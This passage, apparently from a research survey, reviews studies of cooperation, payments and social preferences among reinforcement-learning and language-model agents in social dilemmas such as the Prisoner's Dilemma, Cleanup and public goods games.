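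A temperature setting controlled how often agents tried the action that currently looked worse. The temperature fell during 95,000 steps of training. Weng and Lee then switched learning off, fixed the temperature at 0.10, and measured cooperation over 5,000 steps. Averaged over 30 runs, cooperation fell as D increased and as agents explored more during training. The decline with exploration looked similar with 1,600 and 2,500 agents.

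In this game, neighbours can see an agent's last action and respond to it, so cooperating now may bring cooperation later. The one-move game lacks this incentive, and its negative slope suggests defection at every level of exploration. Exploration makes the neighbours' responses less reliable, which might be enough to explain the decline.

Weng and Lee instead argue that a single network loses the distinction between cooperating and defecting because it has to combine conflicting experience from agents in different situations. In support, they found that the estimated values of the two actions moved closer together as exploration increased. This can't be the whole explanation, because an agent that valued both actions equally would cooperate half the time, but they describe a population dominated by defection.

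Weng and Lee tested their explanation by dividing the agents at random into ten groups, each with its own network. With one network, more exploration steadily lowered the value of D at which cooperation broke down. With ten, that value fell at first and then partly recovered. But the grouped agents cooperated much less to begin with, so Weng and Lee had to define a breakdown as cooperation below 55% for the single network and below 15% for the groups. The groups may have been less sensitive to exploration, but this is poor evidence that sharing a network reduces cooperation.

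Adding both the current temperature and the stage of training to the network's inputs had a clearer effect. Cooperation no longer fell as exploration increased, and even rose slightly. With these inputs, a network can in principle respond differently to a neighbour's defection early in training, when it is more likely to be random. The agents in this study couldn't reward one another, so it remains open whether incentives would protect cooperation in the same way.

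### Cooperating with agents that are similar enough

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) studies agents whose policies may be similar without being identical. Two players, the principals, each submit a policy. Before acting, each policy receives a single number indicating how different the two policies are. A trusted third party might provide this number, or the agents might be able to tell that their policies came from the same code base.

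In earlier work, programs could read each other's full source code, so a program could be written to cooperate only with an identical program. Oesterheld and colleagues object that such transparency is rare in practice and allows many equilibria, some bad for everyone. It is also awkward for neural networks, because at least one network would need to take as input another with as many parameters as its own.

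In their simplest example, a policy cooperates if the difference it perceives is no greater than its threshold. The perceived difference is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus noise, which is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, separately for each player. For one value of its parameter, their Prisoner's Dilemma is the running example with 3 added to every payoff.

If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate and get -1 in the running payoffs. If the first player lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect more often, the gap becomes 0.1 and the first player cooperates 80% of the time. The second player also perceives the gap and cooperates 90% of the time. The first player's payoff is -2 - 0.8 + 1.8 = -1, the same as before, because its partner's cooperation fell by half as much as its own, which is the break-even value of k = 1/2.

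Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium here, but a weak one, because a player who lowers the threshold neither gains nor loses. If cooperating gave the other player more than 2, lowering the threshold would leave a player worse off. Two players that always defect are also in equilibrium, so the signal makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

The outcome also depends on the noise. If the noise distribution has a single peak, as the normal distribution does, both players in this game choose the same threshold in equilibrium, and that threshold is no higher than the peak. With normal noise, players whose thresholds are at the peak cooperate half the time, so neither can expect a payoff above -1.5 in equilibrium.

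Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a much more general result. Any outcome is an equilibrium under some measure of difference if it gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent, which is -2 here. The measure needs only two values, one for when both players submit the policies that the equilibrium prescribes and another for when either does not. The two policies can differ. For example, one player might always cooperate while the other defects a third of the time, which would give them -1.67 and -0.67 respectively.

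A second theorem excludes such unequal outcomes, under stronger assumptions. The game has to be symmetric, and each player's action has to add a fixed amount to each payoff regardless of what the other does, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The measure of difference has to treat the players symmetrically and rate no policy as more similar than an exact copy. Large differences must also reveal little about the opponent. Then both players get the same payoff in any equilibrium, unless another equilibrium is better for one player and at least as good for the other. The proof shows that a player getting less than its opponent could do better by submitting a copy of the opponent's policy.

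To test whether agents could learn such policies, Oesterheld and colleagues built a one-move game in which cooperating meant approximating a complicated function. Mutual cooperation gave each network a payoff of -1, and mutual defection gave each -5. When two networks took turns learning the best reply to each other, all 26 runs ended at or close to mutual defection. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network separately to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. When these networks then trained against each other, they cooperated almost fully at first but soon cooperated less. In the end, 26 of the 28 pairs settled on partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 runs was about -2.77.

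Training against a copy follows the positive slope because every change applies to both players. Later training follows the slope for a player that changes alone, but a player whose policy moves away from its partner's now risks losing the partner's cooperation. The similarity signal creates this risk without either player rewarding the other.

(Philosophers have long debated whether to cooperate with an exact copy of oneself. The question closely resembles Newcomb's problem, in which someone has to decide whether to act on what their choice indicates about a prediction already made. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the debate by asking which policy a principal should submit, which is an ordinary strategic choice.)

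### What the theorems about incentives assume

The results on shared equilibria and on self-play both require a shared policy, and the one on self-play also requires symmetric rewards. Neither is about incentives. The main theoretical results on incentives don't assume a shared policy, and several don't need the agents to be alike in any of the four ways.

The proof by Yang and colleagues requires both players to use LIO. It would still hold if their payoffs were unequal, as long as each player gained from the other's cooperation and the maximum incentive was larger than what either lost by cooperating.

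A shared policy wouldn't reverse the result for LIO either. In the worked example, raising the reward for cooperation by one unit increases the giver's next return by 2δ, where δ is the recipient's step size. If the giver ran the same policy as the recipient, it would also cooperate more, and the increase would be δ. The incentive for cooperation would still grow, though more slowly.

In the table, "terms" means the terms of exchange, such as a common token size or equal shares of reward.

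| Result | Similarity assumed | Does the proof need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: zero-sum gifts add no pure equilibria to a one-move game | None | Not applicable |
| Yang and colleagues: two LIO agents learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Learning rule, rewards | Learning rule: yes. Rewards: no, under the conditions above |
| Altmann and colleagues: the smallest token that makes cooperation worthwhile under MATE | Terms, rewards | Yes, because the formula has one token size and one set of payoffs |
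| Altmann and colleagues: rescaling rewards leaves DRIVE's policy updates unchanged | Terms | Yes. Rewards can differ between agents, but all must change by the same factor and constant |
| Dong and colleagues: punishers lose ground to plain contributors while anyone defects | Learning rule, rewards | No, because the formula follows one naive learner and allows the others any fixed policies |
| Willis and colleagues: the symmetrical self-interest level | Terms | Yes, by definition. The general level allows unequal shares |
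| Christoffersen and colleagues: contracts with one proposer lead to the highest total reward | None | Not applicable |
| Kolumbus and colleagues: with two owners, payments leave neither worse off in equilibrium | None | Not applicable. The agents can use different regret-minimising algorithms |

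## What happens when the agents differ?

Several of the theorems about incentives would still hold if the agents differed, but they give little idea of what learners in a mixed group actually do. In experiments on mixed groups, the total reward can be misleading because it can rise while one member does badly. Any of three outcomes can occur without the others: the group does better, the agent that gives rewards loses by giving them, or that agent gains at the expense of the agents it influences.

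### A paid cooperator with a partner that defects

Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent, which calculates how its rewards will change the recipient's next policy, with a naive learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The naive learner learned to cooperate because the LIO agent rewarded it for doing so. Since the naive learner had no way to give rewards in return, the LIO agent learned to defect. Their combined environment reward settled near -3, the total when exactly one player cooperates.

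The group's total payoff therefore rose by about 1 from the -4 of mutual defection. Excluding rewards between the agents, the LIO agent's payoff rose from -2 to 0 and the naive learner's fell from -2 to -3. Whether the naive learner lost overall depends on the reward it received from the LIO agent. A steady reward of 1.5 would leave it with -1.5, which is better than mutual defection.

The LIO agent's gain depends on whether the rewards it gives are deducted from its own. Yang and colleagues deducted nothing in this game, so the LIO agent kept its full 0, compared with the -1 it gets when both players cooperate. This makes a naive learner a better partner for it than another LIO agent. If the rewards were deducted, the LIO agent would end up below -1, because it has to give more than 1, and it would do better with another LIO agent.

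Payments can also shrink after the recipient has formed a habit. In the asymmetric Escape Room, this left the lever agent worse off than if it had never moved, and the giver gained at its expense.

The recipient may also be able to exploit the giver. In the decentralised version of LIO, the giver simulates how the recipient will learn. A recipient that collected the rewards without learning from them could keep the giver rewarding it for an update that never happens.

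### One shaper can help more than two

*Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) tested opponent shapers, which influence other agents through ordinary moves instead of payments, in groups of three to five players. Its main agent, SHAPER, trains over trials of 1,000 episodes of 100 rounds each. During a trial, the naive learners in the group update after every episode, while SHAPER keeps its parameters fixed and only retains a memory of what has happened. Between trials, an evolutionary search favours the parameters that did best over a whole trial. SHAPER doesn't need the other agents' parameters, but it must train with freshly reset partners many times.

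In their Prisoner's Dilemma, as in the running example, a player gains 1 by defecting and 2 for each partner that cooperates. Suppose three players each get -2 if all defect, and every shaper defects but leads every naive learner to cooperate. The payoffs would be as follows.

| Shapers among the three | Each shaper | Each naive learner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | -2 | -6 |
| One | 2 | -1 | 0 |
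| Two | 0 | -3 | -3 |
| Three | -2 | | -6 |

A single shaper takes most of the gain but still leaves the naive learners better off than they would be without it. With two shapers, the remaining naive learner is worse off than if everyone defected.

In experiments, welfare in the Prisoner's Dilemma was highest when about a third of the players were shapers, and fell when shapers were in the majority and exploited the few naive learners left. In a snowdrift game, more shapers raised welfare because they could more easily leave a naive learner to clear the snow. Across all the games, shapers scored either about as much as their naive partners or far more.

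Adding shapers didn't help in games that need several cooperators. Two shapers succeeded in the three-player versions, where one of them cooperated and the other defected, but shapers failed to coordinate in larger groups. Even a single shaper improved on naive learning less as players were added. (Group size isn't a perfect measure of difficulty. One of the games needs three cooperators whether there are four players or five, and players choosing at random reach that number 31% of the time with four and 50% with five.)

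Souly and colleagues evolved each group of shapers together, and its members never met shapers from another group. Independently owned agents would lack this advantage, and shapers trained separately would probably have even more trouble coordinating.

### Groups with mixed preferences

Agents can share a learning rule and still have different preferences. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, criticised earlier researchers for giving every agent the same mixture of its own and others' rewards. They compared this to the representative agent in economics, a typical individual who stands in for a whole population. They found it striking that researchers kept using identical mixtures, because simulations of separate agents can capture differences that a representative agent leaves out.

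Their agents had social value orientation. If r_i is an agent's own reward and r_others is the average reward of the rest, the agent maximises

r_i - w × |target angle - arctan(r_others / r_i)|

where w is the strength of the preference. An agent with a target of 0° wants the reward for itself, one with 45° wants an equal division, and one with 90° wants the others to have it all.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents in two games, Cleanup and HarvestPatch (a version of Harvest), and drew five agents at random for each episode. For each game, they trained 12 populations in which every agent had the same target, four each at 0°, 45° and 90°. They also trained 80 mixed populations, whose targets came from normal distributions with means from 15° to 75° and standard deviations from 5.6° to 11.3°. In the table, equality is 1 if all agents earn the same and 0 if one agent earns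 everything.

| Targets | HarvestPatch: total | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | -10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The identical altruists earned a high total reward but divided it very unevenly. Most of them worked for the group, while a few specialised in collecting the rewards that this work made possible. Some agent has to collect the rewards, and identical altruists have no obvious way to decide which one. In Escape Room, two agents that cared only about each other's reward could both end up at the lever, with neither going through the door.

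McKee and colleagues therefore also compared the median agent's return. In HarvestPatch it was 27.8 in the mixed populations and 15.8 in the identical ones, and in Cleanup it was 14.4 and 4.2. Both differences were statistically significant.

"Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning" credits diversity, but its design doesn't separate diversity from the average preference. The only mean target that appears in both mixed and uniform populations is 45°. At that mean, the mixed populations earned 98 more in HarvestPatch, a difference of about one and a half standard errors, and both kinds earned almost nothing in Cleanup. The impressive result in Cleanup comes from mixed populations with a mean of 75°, and there were no uniform populations at 75° to compare them with. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets was associated with a slightly higher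 median in HarvestPatch when the mean was high, but with no significant difference in Cleanup. An average preference that is generous without being purely altruistic could explain most of the benefit.

McKee and colleagues also looked at which agents did the work in one successful mixed population from each game. Agents with higher targets cleaned more waste and were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch. They also tended to earn less relative to their partners. These agents may have done well by their own preferences, but they gave up environment reward to the benefit of their more selfish partners.

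### Equal treatment of unequal agents

Preferences about equality cause a different problem when agents face different rewards. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, illustrate it with the payoffs of the running Prisoner's Dilemma, except that the second player gets 5 less in every outcome. (In the story, a previous conviction adds five years to that prisoner's sentence.)

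| First player, second player | Payoffs | Second player is behind by |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | -1, -6 | 5 |
| Cooperate, defect | -3, -5 | 2 |
| Defect, cooperate | 0, -8 | 8 |
| Defect, defect | -2, -7 | 5 |

Suppose both players have inequity aversion, with weights α for being behind and β for being ahead. The second player can narrow the gap by 3 by defecting, whatever the first does, so its advantage from defecting grows from 1 to 1 + 3α. The first player narrows the gap by 3 by cooperating, so it always cooperates if β is above 1/3. The first player then gets -3 and the second gets -5. Compared with mutual defection, the total rises by 1, but the first player loses 1 while the second gains 2, so a preference meant to prevent exploitation has led to it.

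Demir and colleagues compare each agent's performance with its own range instead:

(recent reward - lowest so far) / (highest so far - lowest so far)

Here "recent reward" is a running sum that gives less weight to older rewards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, both players are at 2/3 when they cooperate, so neither is behind. A lone defector is ahead by 1, and if β is above 1, neither player gains by defecting against a cooperator. One weakness is that the range depends on experience. An agent that has never done well has a low maximum, so a mediocre reward can look like a success.

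They made two other changes. The designer chooses a weight that makes agents with more influence over the environment care more about fairness. Agents also learn how others are doing only from the agents they can see, which pass on their latest estimates of everybody else.

Their experiments used ordinary deep Q-learners in Harvest and the Coin Game. In one version of Harvest, five agents got 0.5 per apple and five got 1.5. Under ordinary inequity aversion, the low-reward agents were penalized so heavily for being behind that they stopped moving, and the others took the remaining apples. With social value orientation, the low-reward agents aimed their tagging beams at the high-reward ones. The revised methods removed this difference in targeting and made both types more cooperative. In a Coin Game with the same difference in rewards, ordinary inequity aversion produced some cooperation, while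 the revised version led both agents to collect only their own coins. The main comparisons introduce all three changes together, so they don't show how much each one contributes.

Incentives handle some of these differences better than comparisons do. With the extra five years, cooperating still lowers the second player's payoff by 1, so a payment of 1.5 works as before. Differences in scale are harder to handle. If the second player's original payoffs were doubled, it would need more than 2 to cooperate, but the first player gains only 2 from its cooperation, so no payment would benefit both.

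### Judging others by one's own rewards

The methods above need to know how much other agents earn. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, remove this requirement. During training, each agent observes what the others see and do, but only its own rewards. It learns a function f_i that predicts its own reward from its observation, its action and its next observation. It then applies the same function to agent j:

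estimated reward of j = f_i(j's observation, j's action, j's next observation)

The estimate is of what agent i would have earned in j's place. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the extra five years, the second player would value mutual cooperation at -6 for both players, so the misleading gap of 5 would disappear.

Mohamed and colleagues combined these estimates with existing social preferences. In five-player Escape Room, where three agents must pull the lever, ordinary learners never did. Two of the new methods reached the maximum combined reward of 17.

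The results in five-agent Cleanup show why the total number of apples collected isn't enough to judge a method. In the most productive group, agents observed one another's true rewards and gained reward whenever the others' average reward rose. They collected 1,530 apples, but the poorest agent earned nothing and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Inequity-averse agents that estimated one another's rewards collected about 12% fewer apples, but each did roughly a fifth of the cleaning and ate roughly a fifth of the apples.

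The agents that estimated rewards also did better than inequity-averse agents that observed the true rewards. This doesn't show that estimating helped, because Mohamed and colleagues had also given the estimating agents a prediction of how well each agent would do next, which the others lacked. Without that prediction, an agent that has just eaten looks better off than one that has just cleaned, even though apples will soon grow for the cleaner. When agents could see only part of the map, the prediction made inequity-averse agents stop cooperating, whether they estimated rewards or observed them.

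In the most relevant test, apples were worth 2 to two of the five agents and 1 to the rest. The agents that estimated others' rewards assumed the others valued apples as they did, so their estimates were wrong. Even so, for every preference tested, they divided the reward more evenly than agents with access to the true rewards, and the total reward was similar. Neither kind of agent took the difference in value into account. All the agents ate about the same number of apples, so those that valued apples more received about twice the reward.

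In Harvest, access to the true rewards raised the total reward, but almost all of the increase went to one agent. In Escape Room, every successful method left the same agents at the lever in every episode. A record of who had done well in past episodes helped the agents share the job, but it reduced the total reward to about a quarter of the maximum.

### Gifts for partners that do better than expected

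A generous agent could protect itself by giving only to those who help it. Agents do this under LASE, the method from *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*. Agent j's share of agent i's environment reward is

w_ij = (Q_i(actual actions) - expected Q_i) / ((N - 1) × (highest Q_i - lowest Q_i))

Q_i is agent i's estimate of its own future reward, and N is the number of agents. The expected value averages over what i predicted j might do, with everyone else's actions held fixed. The highest and lowest values come from j's best and worst actions for i. If the result is negative, j gets nothing.

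In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, this simplifies to

share = 1 - predicted probability of cooperating

if the partner cooperates, and 0 if it defects. The agent therefore pays for cooperation only to the extent that it didn't expect it, and a partner that it predicts perfectly gets nothing for cooperating.

The method also needs positive rewards, because giving the cooperator a share of a loss would punish it. If we add 2 to every payoff in the running example and assume that predictions are accurate, we can solve the learning equations in the LASE paper by hand. The table gives the results with the 2 subtracted again.

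| Players | First cooperates | Second cooperates | Payoffs after gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both naive | 0% | 0% | -2, -2 |
| Both LASE | 50% | 50% | -1.5, -1.5 |
| LASE, naive | 0% | 50% | -1.5, -2 |

The last row shows the same pattern as LIO with a naive learner. The LASE agent rewards its partner for cooperating, defects itself, and keeps the whole gain. The naive learner ends up only as well off as under mutual defection, so LASE protects the giver in this game but not the recipient.

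The published experiments used a milder repeated game, in which cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 0.2 and raises its partner's by 1.2. Two LASE agents cooperated about 93% of the time. The one-move equations give 83% for these payoffs, but the agents in the experiment could also respond to the previous round.

In Cleanup, the experimenters first placed a LASE agent with three scripted partners. It gave the most reward to the partner that always cleaned, less to one that acted at random, and the least to one that only went for apples. The cleaner should have become predictable and lost its share. It may have kept its share because the network that predicts actions learns from the LASE agent's own choices and rewards, so its predictions about a very different partner can stay wrong.

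They then placed one LASE agent with three ordinary actor-critic learners, which earn almost nothing on their own. The LASE agent's gifts led one of the learners to clean while the other three agents collected apples. For comparison, they replaced the LASE agent with one trained to maximise the group's total reward. The group earned a similar amount, but that agent did all the cleaning and got nothing for itself.

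The group gained, and the LASE agent didn't end up cleaning for no reward. But it was the only agent giving rewards, and two of its partners ate apples without contributing. This is second-order free-riding. LASE can't prevent this, because it can withhold rewards from agents that don't help but can't stop them from eating the apples.

Groups of only LASE agents also did well. With eight agents in Cleanup, they earned 56.5 in total, compared with 20.8 for inequity-averse agents and 1.3 for LIO. In the four-agent game, LASE scored 0.80 for equality, compared with 0.50 for agents that maximised the total. Ordinary selfish learners scored 0.82 because they all earned next to nothing, so a high equality score does not by itself show that a group did well.

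### Returning favours through ordinary actions

In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) designed an agent called the Reciprocator, which gets an extra internal reward for treating its partner as the partner has treated it. It doesn't give away any of its own reward.

The method measures the influence of one agent on another as the difference between the future reward the second can expect after the first one's action and what it could expect on average, given how the first usually acts. The Reciprocator keeps a running balance:

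new balance = old balance + partner's influence on it - its influence on the partner

At each step, its internal reward is

old balance × its influence on the partner

which is positive if it returns good for good or harm for harm.

Suppose both players of the Prisoner's Dilemma have cooperated half the time. If we ignore later rounds, cooperating has an influence of +1 on the other player and defecting has an influence of -1. If the partner cooperates in the first round while the Reciprocator defects, the balance becomes 1 - (-1) = 2. In the next round, the Reciprocator gets an internal reward of 2 for cooperating and -2 for defecting. This difference of 4 outweighs the 1 it would gain from the game by defecting. If the roles had been reversed, the balance would be -2 and the internal reward would favour defecting.

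Zhou and colleagues ran a tournament of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with exact gradients. It included naive learners, LOLA, and two methods that train in advance on how opponents learn. M-MAML learns a good starting policy, and MFOS learns how to steer an opponent across many episodes. The table gives average rewards per round.

| First player | Second player | First gets | Second gets | Total |
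|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | -1.98 | -1.98 | -3.96 |
| LOLA | Naive | -1.30 | -1.52 | -2.82 |
| M-MAML | Naive | -1.25 | -1.28 | -2.53 |
| MFOS | Naive | -0.65 | -1.88 | -2.53 |
| Reciprocator | Naive | -1.03 | -1.06 | -2.09 |
| Reciprocator | MFOS | -1.06 | -0.98 | -2.04 |

M-MAML and MFOS produced the same total with a naive learner, but M-MAML split it almost equally while MFOS took nearly all the gain. The Reciprocator produced a higher total than either and split it almost equally. The Reciprocator lost to MFOS by 0.08 per round, whereas the naive learner lost by 1.23.

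When agents had to learn from sampled play, this apparent success on all three counts gave way to a cycle. The Reciprocator first taught a naive learner to cooperate. As the learner became predictable, its cooperation no longer counted as a positive influence, and the Reciprocator's internal reward faded. The Reciprocator then began to exploit the learner by defecting. The learner started defecting too, the balance shifted, and the Reciprocator returned to cooperation, restarting the cycle. LASE has a similar weakness because it also treats cooperation as a favour only when it exceeds expectations.

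In the Coin Game, a Reciprocator got a naive learner to collect mostly its own coins, and both earned positive rewards. MFOS gained mainly by reaching coins before its partner could. Two Reciprocators earned about 8 per 32 steps, compared with about 2 in published results for LOLA agents that had to estimate each other's policies. The Reciprocator pairs had an advantage because both players had the internal reward, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge arguably turns the dilemma into a cooperative game.

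The Reciprocator needs to observe its partner's rewards, though it doesn't need information about how the partner learns. Its balance subtracts influence on one agent's reward from influence on the other's, which assumes that both rewards use the same units. If the partner's rewards were on a scale ten times larger, a small favour from the Reciprocator would seem to balance a large one from the partner.

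Zhou and colleagues tested only pairs of agents. In a larger group where each player takes the same action against everyone, a Reciprocator that defects to punish one partner also harms the others. A direct payment can instead target the agent whose behaviour it is meant to change.

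## Do language-model agents reward one another, and does it matter that many are copies?

In the experiments so far, payments changed an agent's behaviour by changing what it learned. Large language models, the text-generating neural networks behind chatbots, usually don't learn while they play, because their parameters stay fixed. A payment is just a number in the prompt, the text the model reads before answering.

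If a prompt describes the Prisoner's Dilemma and adds that the other player will give it 1.5 points for cooperating, a capable model can work out that cooperating now earns 0.5 more than defecting, and can respond in the first round. This avoids the delay that caused ordinary learners with a give action to fail. But while a reinforcement learner's training algorithm makes it respond to reward, a language model responds to the 1.5 points only if it chooses by counting points, which depends on its instructions and earlier training.

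Many agents can run on one model, so a language-model agent might cooperate because it treats a similar co-player's choice as likely to match its own. It might also cooperate because a payment makes it worthwhile, or because its instructions or training favour cooperation. Unless an experiment separates these causes, researchers can easily credit the wrong one.

### Contracts that the models write themselves

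*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of making cooperation worthwhile in four games. The first was the running Prisoner's Dilemma example with 3 added to every payoff, and the second was a three-player public goods game. In the third, the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers choose a price from $2 to $5, and each gains by slightly undercutting the other. In the fourth, the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

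Under the contract mechanism, each player proposes payments that depend on everyone's actions. The players vote on the proposals, and the winning contract takes effect only if they all accept it. The other mechanisms involve no payments:

- With repetition, the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and see the last three rounds.
- With reputation, players change partners every round and see their new partner's record. A fuller version also shows the records of that partner's earlier partners.
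- With mediation, a player can let a mediator choose for it, according to a plan that everybody knows. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player that delegates alone.

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning (working through a problem in text before answering). Every prompt included an instruction to maximise the model's own points. The table gives average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

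| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common, as if users were switching to them. This selection removed most of the difference between contracts, mediation and repetition, even though no model changed its behaviour. Contracts therefore had their clearest advantage in mixed groups that included weaker models. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to a mediator, but a good contract left them a simpler decision.

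The instruction to maximise points was the same throughout, so it can't explain the rise from 0.07 to 0.80. The contracts mostly did what the theory requires. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposals made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the others did, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma 81% did. In the Trust Game, most models succeeded only 50% to 67% of the time. Because the agents voted on the proposals, one good proposal was often enough for the whole group.

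However, this procedure doesn't guarantee a good equilibrium, because rejecting every contract and defecting is still an equilibrium, which it isn't under formal contracts with a single proposer. Contracts were also the only mechanism that failed to solve a Stag Hunt for GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models.

The gains were unequal too. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, while GPT-4o averaged 0.45. In these four games, no outcome gives a higher total than full cooperation, so a model can average more than 1 only at the others' expense. It might do this by negotiating favourable payments or by defecting against cooperators, and the averages don't show which.

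Tewolde and colleagues left gifting for future work. The proof about one-move games suggests that a model that maximises its own points should keep a plain gift.

### Costly rewards without a stated goal

Telling models to maximise points makes the effect of a payment easier to interpret, but it doesn't show whether they would pay for incentives without that instruction. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, using models that are now old and prompts that gave the rules and the history of play but no goal.

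Seven agents played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, each agent first chose between two institutions, only one of which allowed rewards and punishments. It then received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The contributions within each institution were multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among its members. Members of the sanctioning institution could then spend up to 20 more tokens on rewards and punishments. Each token spent on reward gave the recipient 1 token, a zero-sum transfer, while each token spent on punishment took 3 from the recipient.

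If all seven agents join the same institution, an agent that contributes its 20 tokens gets back about 4.6 of them, for a net loss of 15.4. Three reward tokens from each of the other six would make up for this loss. One punishment token from each would take 18 from an agent that contributed nothing, more than the 15.4 it saved by not contributing. But any single agent could save its tokens and leave the rewarding and punishing to the others. The experiment changed the agents' identifiers every round, so an agent couldn't later return the favour to one that had rewarded it.

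The table shows some of the results alongside those from an earlier experiment with people. Free-riders are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Players | Average contribution | Free-riders | Punishments per reward | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | | 1.66 | |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 | 39.8 |
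| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 | 37.0 |

The four models without special training in reasoning contributed the most. Three of them almost always joined the sanctioning institution, and they rewarded far more than they punished, whereas people punished more than they rewarded. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily bring more cooperation.

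The results for o3-mini complicate this, because its average contribution rose across its three reasoning-effort settings while its payoff fell. At high effort it earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 that each agent gets if nobody contributes. Without rewards or punishment, its contributions would have produced an average payoff of about 47.5. Rewards cancel out across the group, so punishment must have destroyed the difference of about 10.5 tokens per agent.

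The experiment also can't show how much the rewards affected contributions, because agents chose their own institution and a model disposed to contribute might have done so without any rewards. All the o3-mini agents at medium effort joined the sanctioning institution but contributed only 11.1 tokens on average, so the institution alone didn't ensure high contributions.

*CoopEval* later found that modern models, with and without reasoning, defected almost every time in one-move games. In its public goods game, even GPT-4o contributed only about 20% of the time. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because *CoopEval* told the models to maximise their points and had them play only one round. Either difference could explain GPT-4o's lower contributions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction.

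### What a similarity score does

A prompt can also encourage cooperation without offering anything for it. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told models that a co-player's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to their own, meaning similar in how the two reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem. They also told the models that both agents were independently trying to maximise their own points and that the other agent had the same information.

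Without any mention of similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma essentially every time. Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. These six were Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%, and GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout. Each model had only ten trials at each score, but differences this large are unlikely to be noise.

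Their equilibrium concept formalises the reasoning that many of the models wrote out. Two players are in a b-similarity equilibrium if neither expects to gain by changing its strategy, assuming that the other will make the same change with probability b and otherwise stay as it is. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the break-even point is b = 1/2, as it was for policies that change together. Only mutual defection is stable below that point, and only mutual cooperation is stable above it. The concept reduces to a symmetric Nash equilibrium when b = 0, and when b = 1 it requires players to choose the strategy that is best for everyone if everyone uses it. Some games have no b-similarity equilibrium for values of b between 0 and 1.

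When two agents share a policy, changing one changes the other. Here, the player only treats its own choice as evidence of what the other player will choose, and this kind of reasoning is controversial in decision theory. GPT-5.4 mini rejected it even at 100% similarity, arguing that defection was better whatever the other player did.

The concept predicted some of the models' behaviour well. When each player's cooperation gave the other 5 instead of 2, the threshold dropped to 20%, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once the score reached a level between 10% and 30%. Multiplying all payoffs by 3 or 10 doesn't change the threshold, and it didn't qualitatively change the models' behaviour. With high reasoning effort, Gemini switched sharply to cooperation at 50%. The models fit the prediction less well in the three-player public goods game, where the predicted threshold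 is also 50%. DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, and Claude stopped cooperating altogether.

### When the similarity isn't real

Gemini and Claude still cooperated at high similarity scores even when the prompt explained that the score came from comparing random coin tosses assigned to the two agents. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly identified the score as noise, but when it was 100% they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively. The wording of the prompt also affected cooperation. When it gave the percentage by which the agents differed, Gemma cooperated only if the difference was 0%.

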